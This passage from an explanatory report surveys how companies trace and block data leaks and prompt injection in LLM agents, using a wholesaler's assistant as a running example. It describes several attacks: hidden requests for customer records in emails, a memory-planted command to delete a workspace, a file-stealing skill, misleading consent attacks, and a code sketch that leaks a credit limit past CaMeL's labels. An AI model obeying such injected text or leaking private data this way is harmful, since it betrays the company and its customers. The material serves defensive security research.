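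Some gaps are inside the company's own system. Suppose the clerk had told the assistant not to discuss customers' credit with suppliers. The conversation then grew too long, so the harness replaced the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary left out the instruction, the assistant broke a rule that was no longer in its context, and a log of tool calls would not show when the rule was lost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which compaction methods kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

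The two researchers count eight points at which a harness moves information, including compaction, saving a note to memory, merging old notes, handing a task to another agent and returning to an earlier state after an error. They built a harness that writes a record at all eight points and ran it 240 times, with a planted fault in half the runs. They then checked how often each kind of record led back to the step where the fault began.

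| Records available | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| Standard trace in the OpenTelemetry format | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| All eight points | 98.3% |
| All eight points, without links showing which text came from which | 48.3% |

The records averaged 524 bytes and typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write, so storage and speed are poor reasons not to keep them. The percentages are less reliable because they depend on which faults the researchers chose. There were six kinds of fault with 20 examples each, so a log that revealed every example of one kind and none of the other five would score 16.7%. The researchers also chose faults that their records were designed to capture, so 98.3% is close to a best case.

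### Three kinds of flow

Even a company with complete records has to work out whether a given piece of text influenced a later action. For conventional software, security engineers use taint tracking, which labels data from an untrusted source and carries the label whenever the program copies the data or computes with it. A label on a customer's delivery note would follow the note from the sales database into the accounting system. Taint tracking stops working at a language model because the code doesn't show which parts of the context influenced the output.

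*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) distinguishes three ways a source can affect a sink, all of which occur in harmless work.

In *explicit content propagation*, the source's content reaches the sink, possibly reworded. A supplier writes, "Our Leeds depot is short-staffed, so expect orders two days late until 14 March." The assistant tells Marsh Foods, "Deliveries will take an extra 48 hours until mid-March because the warehouse doesn't have enough people." The two sentences give the same information but share only the words "until" and "March".

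In *implicit control influence*, the source changes what the agent does, but none of its content appears in the result. For example, the assistant reads in an office guide that questions about late orders belong in the supplier channel. It then posts "When will order 4471 arrive?" there instead of sending an email, and the post contains nothing from the guide.

In *asynchronous provenance reuse*, the agent stores something and uses it in a later session. On Monday the assistant reads an email with a supplier's new price for napkins and saves the price to memory. On Thursday another clerk asks for a quotation, and the assistant uses the saved price. Thursday's log starts with a memory lookup, while the email is in Monday's log.

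Searching for exact text would miss much of this. A search for "£40,000" would not find the post in the supplier channel, where the assistant wrote "40k". For the office guide, there is no copied text to find. The napkin price might match exactly, but only if someone thought to search Monday's log. The same price could also appear in a dozen unrelated emails.

### How NeuroTaint traces a flow

Cai and his co-authors built a tool called NeuroTaint to detect all three. A company attaches it to the agent beforehand and lists which tools count as sources and sinks. NeuroTaint then analyses the recorded run afterwards, in three steps:

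1. **Build a provenance graph.** The graph has a node for each tool call, and its links carry labels that identify the source of the data. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves it. This connects Thursday's quotation to Monday's email.
2. **Compare the texts.** For each sink, NeuroTaint takes every source that the graph connects to it. It looks first for a canary, a unique code that it attached to the source's output during the run, and then for shared passages. If neither turns up, it compares meanings, as described below.
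3. **Remove the source.** If the texts don't match, NeuroTaint replaces the source's output with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found". It shows a language model the original and edited histories and asks whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

To compare meanings, a small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors *a* and *b*, the similarity is

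similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. NeuroTaint normally requires at least 0.60, or 0.85 for text that the agent retrieved from memory. It also splits long documents into chunks, because one relevant paragraph has little effect on the score of a whole web page.

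NeuroTaint would catch the office guide in the removal step. Without the guide, the model would probably predict that the agent emails the supplier instead of posting in the channel. NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent to check this prediction, and its confidence score is the model's own estimate. Rerunning the agent would not be conclusive either, because agents sometimes choose different tools by chance.

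Removing one source at a time can also miss a flow when two sources contain the same information. If two emails both mention the staff shortage in Leeds, removing either one alone would not have stopped the assistant from warning Marsh Foods, so the test finds that neither contributed. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a similar removal test works when content is duplicated. The score is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen real flow above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 50%. The removal test scored between 54% and 69%, depending on the model.

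Their own method scored at least 99% on the same cases. It examines attention, which is how a model draws on earlier text as it produces each new word. A model may attend to text without using it, so the team trained the method on labelled examples to tell the two apart. When they set it to miss about 1% of real flows, it correctly ruled out 44% to 66% of the inputs that the output had not used. An auditor needs access to the model's internal workings to use the method, although an openly available model can stand in for a closed one with little loss of accuracy. Most of the tests used single model calls in ordinary programs, and long agent runs may be harder.

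### How accurate NeuroTaint is

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, a source really did affect a sink. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real flows that the tool detects. NeuroTaint raised 203 alarms, 187 of them correct, so its precision was 187 / 203 = 0.921 and its recall was 187 / 200 = 0.935. The F1 score combines the two:

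F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.928

The researchers compared it with FIDES, a system designed to block forbidden flows while an agent runs. The last column of the table is calculated for a tool that raises an alarm every time.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES | Alarm every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flows detected, out of 200 | 187 | 108 | 200 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 | 200 |
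| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 | 0.667 |

FIDES did worse than a tool that always raises an alarm, so beating it on this benchmark is not much of an achievement. It raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, possibly because it did not work properly with them. Without those four, its F1 rises to 0.58, still far below NeuroTaint's 0.93.

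The researchers who built the tool also built TaintBench, and they designed it around the three kinds of flow that the tool looks for. Two of them checked the labels independently and finalized them before comparing the tools. This guards against some bias, but the choice of scenarios could still favour their tool. On two older benchmarks from other teams, the tools performed almost equally. Those benchmarks test whether an agent did something unsafe, which TaintBench does not, so they neither confirm nor contradict the large gap on TaintBench.

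Most of NeuroTaint's false alarms on TaintBench came from scenarios in which the source and the sink concern the same topic but neither affects the other. It flagged all 14 of these, and only two of the other 186 harmless scenarios. At the wholesaler, where half the mailbox may be about late deliveries, texts that share a topic without affecting each other would be common. If such cases had made up half of TaintBench's harmless scenarios and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have been about 0.65.

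A second review of the alarms may help. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 alarms and decided which actions to block, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and only eight of the real flows. However, its instructions included a warning that some alarms might come from overlapping topics and guidance on how to treat the benchmark's test markers.

The benchmark also gives an idea of how many flows exact matching can find. Copied or nearly copied text was the main evidence in 60 of the 200 real flows. Another 100 required comparing meanings or fragments, and 40 required the removal step. The researchers chose this mix, so the proportions in a real office could be quite different.

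### Tracing backward and forward

NeuroTaint determines whether a particular source affected a particular sink. After a leak, the company also has to find out what else the source affected. For this, Li and colleagues propose Agent-BOM, a graph that covers more of the system than NeuroTaint does. It is named after the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components.

The graph has two layers. The static layer contains what the agent has available, including its model, prompts, tools, skills, code and long-term memory. The run-time layer contains what happened in a particular run, including the inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. Links connect each step to the next, to the tools and memories it used, and to any other agents it affected. Nodes and links can also carry security information, such as whether a source is trusted or whether a user confirmed an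 action.

An audit of the leaked credit limit could start at the post in the supplier channel. The auditor would trace backward from the post to the assistant's decision, then to the context it used, and then to the sources of that context, which might be the customer record and an email from a stranger. Tracing forward from that email would show whether the assistant also saved part of it to memory, in which case deleting the post would not end the problem. Finally, the auditor would check the path against a rule. For example, the wholesaler might require a clerk to confirm before customer data leaves the company, and the graph would show that no one did.

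Li and colleagues tried this in OpenClaw with GPT-5. They staged four composite attacks that together covered ten risk categories listed by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. In one, the attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule to memory and carried it out in a later session. The audit traced the deletion back through the memory to the attacker's message. The other attacks used a weather skill that stole files, a message altered on its way between agents, and a rogue agent whose instructions led another to send email without the user's approval.

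Four successes show that the method can work, but not how reliable it is. The team staged the attacks, so they knew what each graph should contain. Since every case was an attack, the results don't show how often the rules would raise an alarm during ordinary work.

The graph also depends on detailed recording. The researchers had to add recording points to OpenClaw to capture how it assembled its context and prompts, and a customer can't do that to a product that hides these steps. The graph also includes the model's reasoning, but a model's account of why it acted may be wrong. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness write every record and never rely on the model to report what it read.

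### Records that reveal tampering

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. This matters most when the attacker has had access to the company's systems, or when the company has a reason to hide its own mistake. Nian and colleagues describe a firewall called Aegis that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the company's policies, and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. In each case it adds a record to a hash chain. If *H* is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, the fingerprint of record *n* is

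h(n) = H(record n + h(n − 1))

If someone later changes the recipient in record 17, its fingerprint and all later ones will no longer match. A forger could recalculate those fingerprints, so Aegis also signs its records with a secret key, which the forger would have to steal.

Aegis delayed 1,000 consecutive calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of them by at most 23.1 milliseconds. A clerk would not notice this, because a model usually takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Most of the delay probably comes from scanning and checking the call, since Shah and Kathrotia's simpler records took a small fraction of a millisecond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

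A tamper-evident record can still be incomplete. Suppose the assistant tries to post Marsh Foods' whole record, a policy check blocks it, and the assistant then tries a shorter version, which a clerk approves. If the log contains only the final post, an auditor can't distinguish this from a run in which nothing went wrong. A single missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If the log has no field for approvals, the company can't find out whether any post was approved. Aegis records blocks and approvals, but only part of the chain of delegation. In the example where Ruth requests her manager's file, it would reliably identify the personnel agent but not necessarily Ruth.

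Nian and his co-authors also tested what an auditor can recover when no logs survive. A secret key makes each agent's model slightly more likely to use certain words, and an auditor with the keys can work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a harder test, with every agent's identity removed from the text, it was right about 21% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The company has to set this up in advance, and the method can only show which agent wrote a passage, not where the information in it came from.

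### What inspecting the code can find

Some of the paths data might take are visible before an agent runs. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that reads an agent's code and its MCP configuration files. It checks the code for tools that pass unchecked input to dangerous operations, such as running a command. It checks the configuration files for exposed passwords, access to too many files and servers from unverified sources. It can also connect to a running MCP server and check the tool descriptions for hidden instructions.

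On a test set with 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11. The Agent Audit team built the test set. Ten of the flaws were in MCP configuration, and Semgrep found none of those. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it can miss flaws that span more than one, and it analyses languages other than Python only superficially.

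Nian and colleagues ran the same scanner on six open-source agent projects and obtained 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers treat the findings as indirect evidence that such projects are hard to audit, because a project without basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scanner did not assess the projects' logs, and a project with poor security can still keep excellent logs. The researchers acknowledge that the scanner, Aegis and the method for recovering authorship all come from their own group.

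A scanner's findings may also include flaws that nobody could exploit. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows the inspection with an attack. The tool maps how an agent's components call one another, marks suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards, and looks for paths from an outside input to a dangerous operation. It then leads the agent through a realistic conversation to see whether the path works. The tool confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in five popular coding agents, and 12 of them now have numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. On average, an audit took about 40 minutes per agent, proposed 14 paths and confirmed 8.8 vulnerabilities, so a fair number of paths that looked dangerous in the code did not work when tested.

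In a comparison on Langflow, an application for building agents, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities, while Agent Audit found none that the team could confirm. This result suggests caution about the 617 findings, which nobody appears to have tested in the same way.

Before a leak, inspection could help the wholesaler find a tool that mishandles data or a step that writes no log. After a leak, it narrows down where to look but can't show which path the credit limit took.

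### When the cause remains unclear

Reid and colleagues describe three ways that attributing a failure can go wrong. In the simplest, part of the record is missing. When several agents share a task, the information is spread across their separate contexts, so no single log contains all of it. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each message along with what the receiving agent took it to mean. In the unwanted napkins case, a log line reading "last order = most recent order" would have revealed the mistake.

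Even a complete record may not contain a single decisive step. Suppose the clerk's request was vague, the customer record listed the credit limit beside the delivery details, a supplier asked by email how important the customer was, and the assistant treated the limit as relevant to that question. The limit might have stayed private if any one of these had been different, so removing them one at a time would identify four causes, none of which was clearly a mistake.

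Benchmarks suggest that the decisive step is hard to find even for people and models with the logs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a 2025 study of failed multi-agent runs in which the best of three methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases, though newer methods do better. They also cite a study of software repairs that passed their tests but left security holes, in which judges agreed more often on the type of error than on the exact turn where it began. Shah and Kathrotia's own 98.3% is consistent with this because it came from planted faults, which have a decisive step by design.

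Finally, the harm may have no single cause. In the simulated market crash described earlier, 400 agents each sold 300 shares within four minutes. Each agent's sales lowered the price by less than two cents, so a test that removes one agent at a time would not identify any of them as a cause. But removing all 400 would have made the calculated fall about $6 smaller. A better log would not resolve this, since the investigator already knows what every agent did.

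*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers a proof that assigning responsibility can face a similar limit. It sets four conditions for holding one party responsible. The party must have contributed to the outcome, its responsibility must not exceed what it could have foreseen, its share must be more than nominal, and the scheme must leave no responsibility unassigned. According to the theorem, no scheme can meet all four once the combined autonomy of a group of people and agents passes a threshold and their interactions form a feedback loop. Schemes that meet all four do exist below the threshold. The paper checked its predictions on 3,000 artificial groups, so we don't know how many real companies are above the threshold.

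The theorem covers schemes that assign responsibility for an outcome to one party, and doesn't rule out sharing it. If the wholesaler's and the supplier's agents cause a loss together, a contract that divides such losses in advance may therefore help the two companies more than searching their logs for one agent to blame.

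## Restricting routes before they form

The wholesaler would do better to stop the assistant from posting Marsh Foods' credit limit than to rely on a contract, which can divide a loss but can't undo the disclosure to a supplier. The wholesaler could change a few settings, or it could replace the assistant with one whose software checks where data came from before allowing it to be sent out.

### Simple limits

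The simplest limits each remove one part of the lethal trifecta. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to keep any agent from having all three parts while research on prompt injection matures.

The company can give the assistant fewer tools for each task. The assistant needs only the mailbox search to find out who has complained about late deliveries. Without the email, chat and web tools, it can't communicate externally, whatever it reads. Tool Filter automates this restriction by having the model choose the tools at the start of a task. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted instructions. The filter cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. But it has to leave the tools that a task needs, and an attacker can misuse those.

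Software can also take tools away during a run. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with an imaginary one that carries out the same plan but never obeys injected text. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one could also leak. Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, the software permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The proof covers agents that fix their plan beforehand and injections that trigger a single call. Revoking the tools even one step later leaves the agent vulnerable. Without these tools, the assistant could summarise a complaint but not reply to it. Dongol's standard doesn't count this limitation, because the imaginary agent loses the same tools.

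Separate agents can keep untrusted content away from private data, but free text passed between them can defeat the separation, as it did when the price list got one agent to run a program for another. A structured handoff restricts what the reading agent can pass on, for example to "yes" or "no", or to one of eight categories of complaint. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so an attacker who controls the reading agent controls one bit in the first case and three in the second. Three bits are enough to change "late" to "damaged", but not to convey an instruction to run a file. The handoff also discards the customer's own explanation of the problem.

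A list of permitted destinations limits an agent's external communication. Frontier Model Forum suggests allowing the agent to email only approved recipients. It also suggests letting the agent read email only from trusted senders, which reduces its exposure to untrusted content, and giving it access to less of the inbox, which reduces the private data it can reach. A destination list would not have protected Marsh Foods' credit limit, because the supplier channel would have been on the list.

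### Permissions written for each request

These limits are either the same for every request or depend only on which tools the request needs. A system called Progent sets narrower limits. Before any tool runs, it uses the user's request to generate a policy that lists the permitted tools and constrains their arguments. If a clerk asks the assistant to email an invoice to Marsh Foods, the policy might permit one email to that customer's address.

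*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) reports that an agent completed only 12% of later tasks when its policy was fixed at the first request. Writing a new policy for each request raised this to 68% but created a weakness at compaction, when the harness summarises older messages. In all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message, and Progent looks for the request in user messages.

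In one test, the user named a payee, an attacker's notice gave a different account as plain data, and the user then asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies written from the user's own words never permitted it. The team therefore authenticates each user message when it arrives and gives the policy writer only those messages, word for word, while the agent continues to read the summary. In 40 attacked runs with this change, no action by an attacker succeeded.

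### Labels that travel with data

Information flow control checks both an action and what influenced it. It labels data and blocks actions that the labels forbid. Dorothy Denning gave it a mathematical form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). The lattice is a set of labels ordered from least to most restrictive, with a rule for combining any two. Data may move only to places whose label is at least as restrictive as its own.

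For the assistant, each label has two parts. "Untrusted" is more restrictive than "trusted", and "private" is more restrictive than "public". Mixed data takes the more restrictive value of each part:

(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)

The sign "⊔" means "combined with". If outsiders can't edit the shared documents and customers can't fill in their own records, the assistant's data starts with these labels:

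| Source | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | Trusted | Public |
| Customer records | Trusted | Private |
| Shared documents | Trusted | Private |
| Mailbox | Untrusted | Private |
| Web page | Untrusted | Public |

Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. Under the trust rule, an agent may take a consequential action only if everything that influenced that action is trusted. Under the secrecy rule, the agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

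When the assistant finds the complaint email in which the attacker hid a request for customer data, its context becomes untrusted and private. It then looks up the customer records and tries to email them to the attacker. The trust rule blocks the email because an outsider's text may have prompted it, and the secrecy rule blocks it because the attacker isn't allowed to read the records. Neither rule depends on what the complaint says, so rewording it would not help the attacker. The secrecy rule would also have kept Marsh Foods' credit limit out of the supplier channel, even if no attacker was involved.

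### When labels block useful work

Two secrecy labels are too crude for a company that writes to its customers. If everything is either public or private, the secrecy rule blocks all 1,008 of the tool sequences in which the assistant reads private data before sending something, including every reply to a complaint. A finer label lists who may read each item. Marsh Foods may read its own record, and a supplier may read its own emails, but only the wholesaler's staff may read a mixture of the two:

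{staff, Marsh Foods} ∩ {staff, supplier} = {staff}

The labels still accumulate as the assistant works:

| The assistant reads | Trust | Who may read the context | Email to Marsh Foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | Trusted | Anyone | Allowed |
| Marsh Foods' record | Trusted | Staff and Marsh Foods | Allowed |
| The supplier's apology | Untrusted | Staff | Blocked by both rules |

The clerk wanted the assistant to tell Marsh Foods what the supplier had said, and the rules now forbid it. As with taint tracking, the software can't determine what influenced the model's output, so it can't safely remove a label. When Costa and colleagues applied the rules to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20% on Slack tasks.

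### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built FIDES to reduce this cost. It was a poor tool for tracing flows on TaintBench, but its designers meant it for blocking them. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data and shows the model only a name for it. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to chase order 4471 if Marsh Foods' latest email complains about a delay:

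1. The assistant searches the mailbox. FIDES stores the email's text and shows the model a name such as `#search_mail_0.body`.
2. The model asks a second, isolated model whether the stored text complains about a delay, and permits only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The isolated model has no tools.
3. FIDES reveals the answer. Its label shows that untrusted text influenced it, but also that it carries only one bit, and the company's policy can accept so small an influence.
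4. The assistant asks the supplier about the order.

The assistant can also pass on text it hasn't read. It could have the isolated model summarise an email, then send the summary to a named colleague. An attacker could still distort the summary, but could not use it to choose the recipient.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that private data does not flow directly into places where outsiders can see it. Outsiders may still infer something about that data from the agent's decisions. The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's message, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It would therefore not cover a connector whose provider adds hostile instructions to its tool description.

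The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The percentages are tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

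With label checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent. The gap was 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model that handled the stored names better. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so hiding the data does not replace the checks.

The zeros depend partly on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a real company has to guess which fields attackers will use. The researchers also discounted a few attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successes, for example because the rules had blocked the call.

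Hiding data can also lead an agent to guess. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if any transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the description of one large transaction, so the model judged it by the amount alone and changed the password. The rules allowed this because everything the model had seen was trusted.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the agent's program before the agent reads any untrusted data. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted language similar to Python. For the late delivery, the program might be:

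```
emails = search_mail("Marsh Foods late delivery")
order = ask_isolated_model("Which order is late?", emails)
post_to_supplier_channel("When will " + order + " arrive?")
```

A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the company's policies before each tool call. The isolated model reads the emails but can only return a value. A hostile email could therefore change the order number or replace it with other text, but it could not add a fourth line to the program that emails the customer list to a stranger. A policy can also block the program from posting a value that came from an untrusted email.

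This protection assumes that the planning model writes a sensible program and that the interpreter tracks every value correctly. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an exception to the first assumption, found by rerunning CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, which let the file's author choose the tool. Some attacks succeeded this way when policy checks were off.

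The fixed program still accounts for much of CaMeL's security. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a call or a file that no reasonable program for the task would include. Policy checks matter for the other 47, but with GPT-5.2, turning them on reduced the share of banking tasks CaMeL completed from 66.7% to 37.5%.

### Leaks through decisions

An agent can reveal a secret without copying any of it. If a program emails an outsider only when Marsh Foods' credit limit is above £30,000, the email's arrival gives the answer, even if the text is just "hello". CaMeL blocks this simple version because the decision to send depends on private data. Garby and colleagues showed that it misses a less direct version, which in the wholesaler's case would look like this:

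```
high = True
check = True
if credit_limit > 30000: check = False
if check: high = False
if high: send_email(outsider, "hello")
```

If the limit is £40,000, the third line sets `check` to false and the interpreter labels it private. The fourth line then does nothing, so `high` stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the limit is £20,000, the fourth line sets `high` to false and no email goes out. The interpreter misses this leak because it updates labels only for assignments it runs, and here the secret determines which assignment it skips.

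One such answer reveals little, but CaMeL also retries failed programs in an outer loop that does not track labels, so a program could collect many answers. Six yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a credit limit set in whole thousands up to £64,000, since it has 64 possible values. An outsider would find it hard to plant such a program, because the planning model writes the first version before reading any outside text. The example therefore shows a gap in CaMeL's guarantee more than an easy attack on the wholesaler.

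Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, to close the gap. They proved that it satisfies a form of noninterference, a stronger property than explicit secrecy. Under this property, private inputs can't change the public results or how likely each one is, though they may still affect whether the program finishes. A proof checker verified the proof, which also covers programs that a model writes during a run. Costa and colleagues had rejected noninterference for FIDES as too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid any public action after the agent read something private.

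The LLMbda calculus allows useful work through endorsement, an explicit command that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Endorsement can't make private data public, and a reviewer can find each use in the program. Randori, an agent the researchers wrote in the language, tests its program on simulated tools before running it on real ones. The table compares Randori with CaMeL on the banking tasks, using GPT-5.2.

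| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, checks always on | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. There were only 16 tasks, so the margin of error on each completion rate is roughly 20 percentage points or more. Endorsement also explains part of Randori's advantage. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement lowered completion from 75.0% to 62.5%.

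Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the program endorsed what it read because it could not pay any bill without doing so.

### Checks just before each call

Some outsiders can get private data without injecting commands, by asking for it in a misleading way. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose instructions told them to verify identity and consent before sharing anything. When the attacks presented disclosure as routine shared work or split a request between two channels, the model often failed to recognise that the consent rule applied. In some tests the agent wrote nothing private, but its actions showed which facts were true. Against one elaborate set of instructions, these attacks exposed 43.8% to 75.6%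 of the private items, while older attacks exposed at most 3%.

The FlowSeal defence labels each private record with its owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares data. Ordinary code determines when to run a check, so a confused agent can't skip it. If the destination is unknown and the agent may have used protected records, a separate model compares those records with the proposed output and returns only "safe" or "blocked". FlowSeal reduced leakage to between 0% and 3.3% across eight attacks. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one attack exposed 34.7% of the private items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal.

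FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks that didn't require the agent to share private data, close to the 75.9% of the most useful competing defence. When sharing was appropriate and the owner would have agreed, FlowSeal disclosed the data in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. Its proof of confidentiality also doesn't cover mistakes by the checking model, so the guarantee still depends on a probabilistic judgement. Shim and colleagues criticise FIDES for leaving enforcement to the model, but in FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it, ordinary code checks the labels.

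Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PACE* why a check when the agent acts can catch an attack that a review at installation misses. They describe a mail skill whose code always sends whatever text the model writes. A harmless version instructs the model to use a fixed template, and a malicious version instructs it to include a password from its context. The code is identical in both, and a reviewer may not recognise the difference in the written instructions. Just before the call, the software has access to the actual recipient and text, the data that the agent has read, and the user's request.

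PACE uses this information to check whether there is a recorded path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe action, and whether the user's request authorised the action's specific effects. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced usefulness by at most three percentage points. An attacker that adapted to the defence failed on all 30 targets, though its true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5%.

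The proofs cover a different configuration from the one the team tested. The certified configuration preserves every block and rechecks the final call. The tested one can restore a call that one check had blocked, or repair a call and send it without rechecking. Its small loss of usefulness therefore doesn't show how much usefulness the certified configuration would lose.

### Asking a person

Many products leave the last check to the user, but the value of an approval depends on what it covers. In one of Dongol's examples, a user named Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then permits the next email, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can make the agent use up that approval by sending private data before it sends the reply. If the approval covers the exact text and recipient, the monitor blocks any email that differs from the one Alice approved.

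People also approve requests they should refuse. Willison quotes a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow an action, would have blocked 89% of the same commands.

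The website Hyrax reports that refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more carefully because plans appear less often and include more explanation. The wholesaler could therefore ask a clerk to approve a whole task, including its recipients and data, and ask her again only if the assistant would go beyond what she approved.

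The study probably doesn't measure how carefully people protect their own data, since paid testers have less to lose. On the other hand, the planted command was clearly dangerous, and a credit limit inside a polite message to a supplier would be harder to notice. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier outperforms its customers.

If a person reviewed what the classifier let through and still caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, about 9.5% (0.11 × 0.864) would get past both. Willison (2026) describes another kind of classifier failure, in which auto mode allowed a malicious program to start, then blocked the command Claude issued to stop it. He agrees with Johann Rehberger that unattended coding agents should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no accessible passwords or keys.

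### Official guidance

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) also treats authentication, authorisation and input validation as basic protections, but warns that agent systems create risks beyond them. It refers readers to the April 2026 guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* for more on those risks.

According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the weaknesses the agency identifies include poor access controls, badly designed approvals, tokens that companies don't manage throughout their life, and limited audit logs. The MCP specification says the protocol can't enforce consent or privacy itself, so the people who build the applications and servers have to.

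McClellan's post for the software company Speakeasy, *The NSA's MCP security baseline*, summarizes the guidance as four requirements. Companies should protect messages cryptographically against alteration, apply least privilege at each tool call, keep audit records that reveal tampering, and establish a chain of trust between clients, gateways and servers. PACE enforces something close to least privilege at each call. None of the four requirements would by itself stop the assistant from sending permitted data to a permitted recipient for a bad reason.

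### Better models or outside enforcement

Developers disagree about how much of this machinery they will need as models improve. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, a single injection attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, which supports the view that training can make successful injections rare. Shim and colleagues left injection out of their tests partly for this reason, citing OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. A well-trained model can also read an unexpected email, change its plan and answer the customer, which an agent with a fixed program often can't do.

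Those who favour enforcement outside the model reply that a model that rarely fails against known attacks may still fail against a new one. Dongol cites research in which attacks tailored to their targets bypassed twelve recent defences. Information flow control can rule out whole classes of action, whatever the model has read, if the labels and the surrounding software are correct.

Fei and colleagues proved a limit that no amount of training can remove. Take a system that sees only text, with nothing else to show who wrote it. Let *p*(genuine) be the chance that it acts on a genuine record, and *p*(forged) the chance that it acts on a forged one. Then

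p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ D

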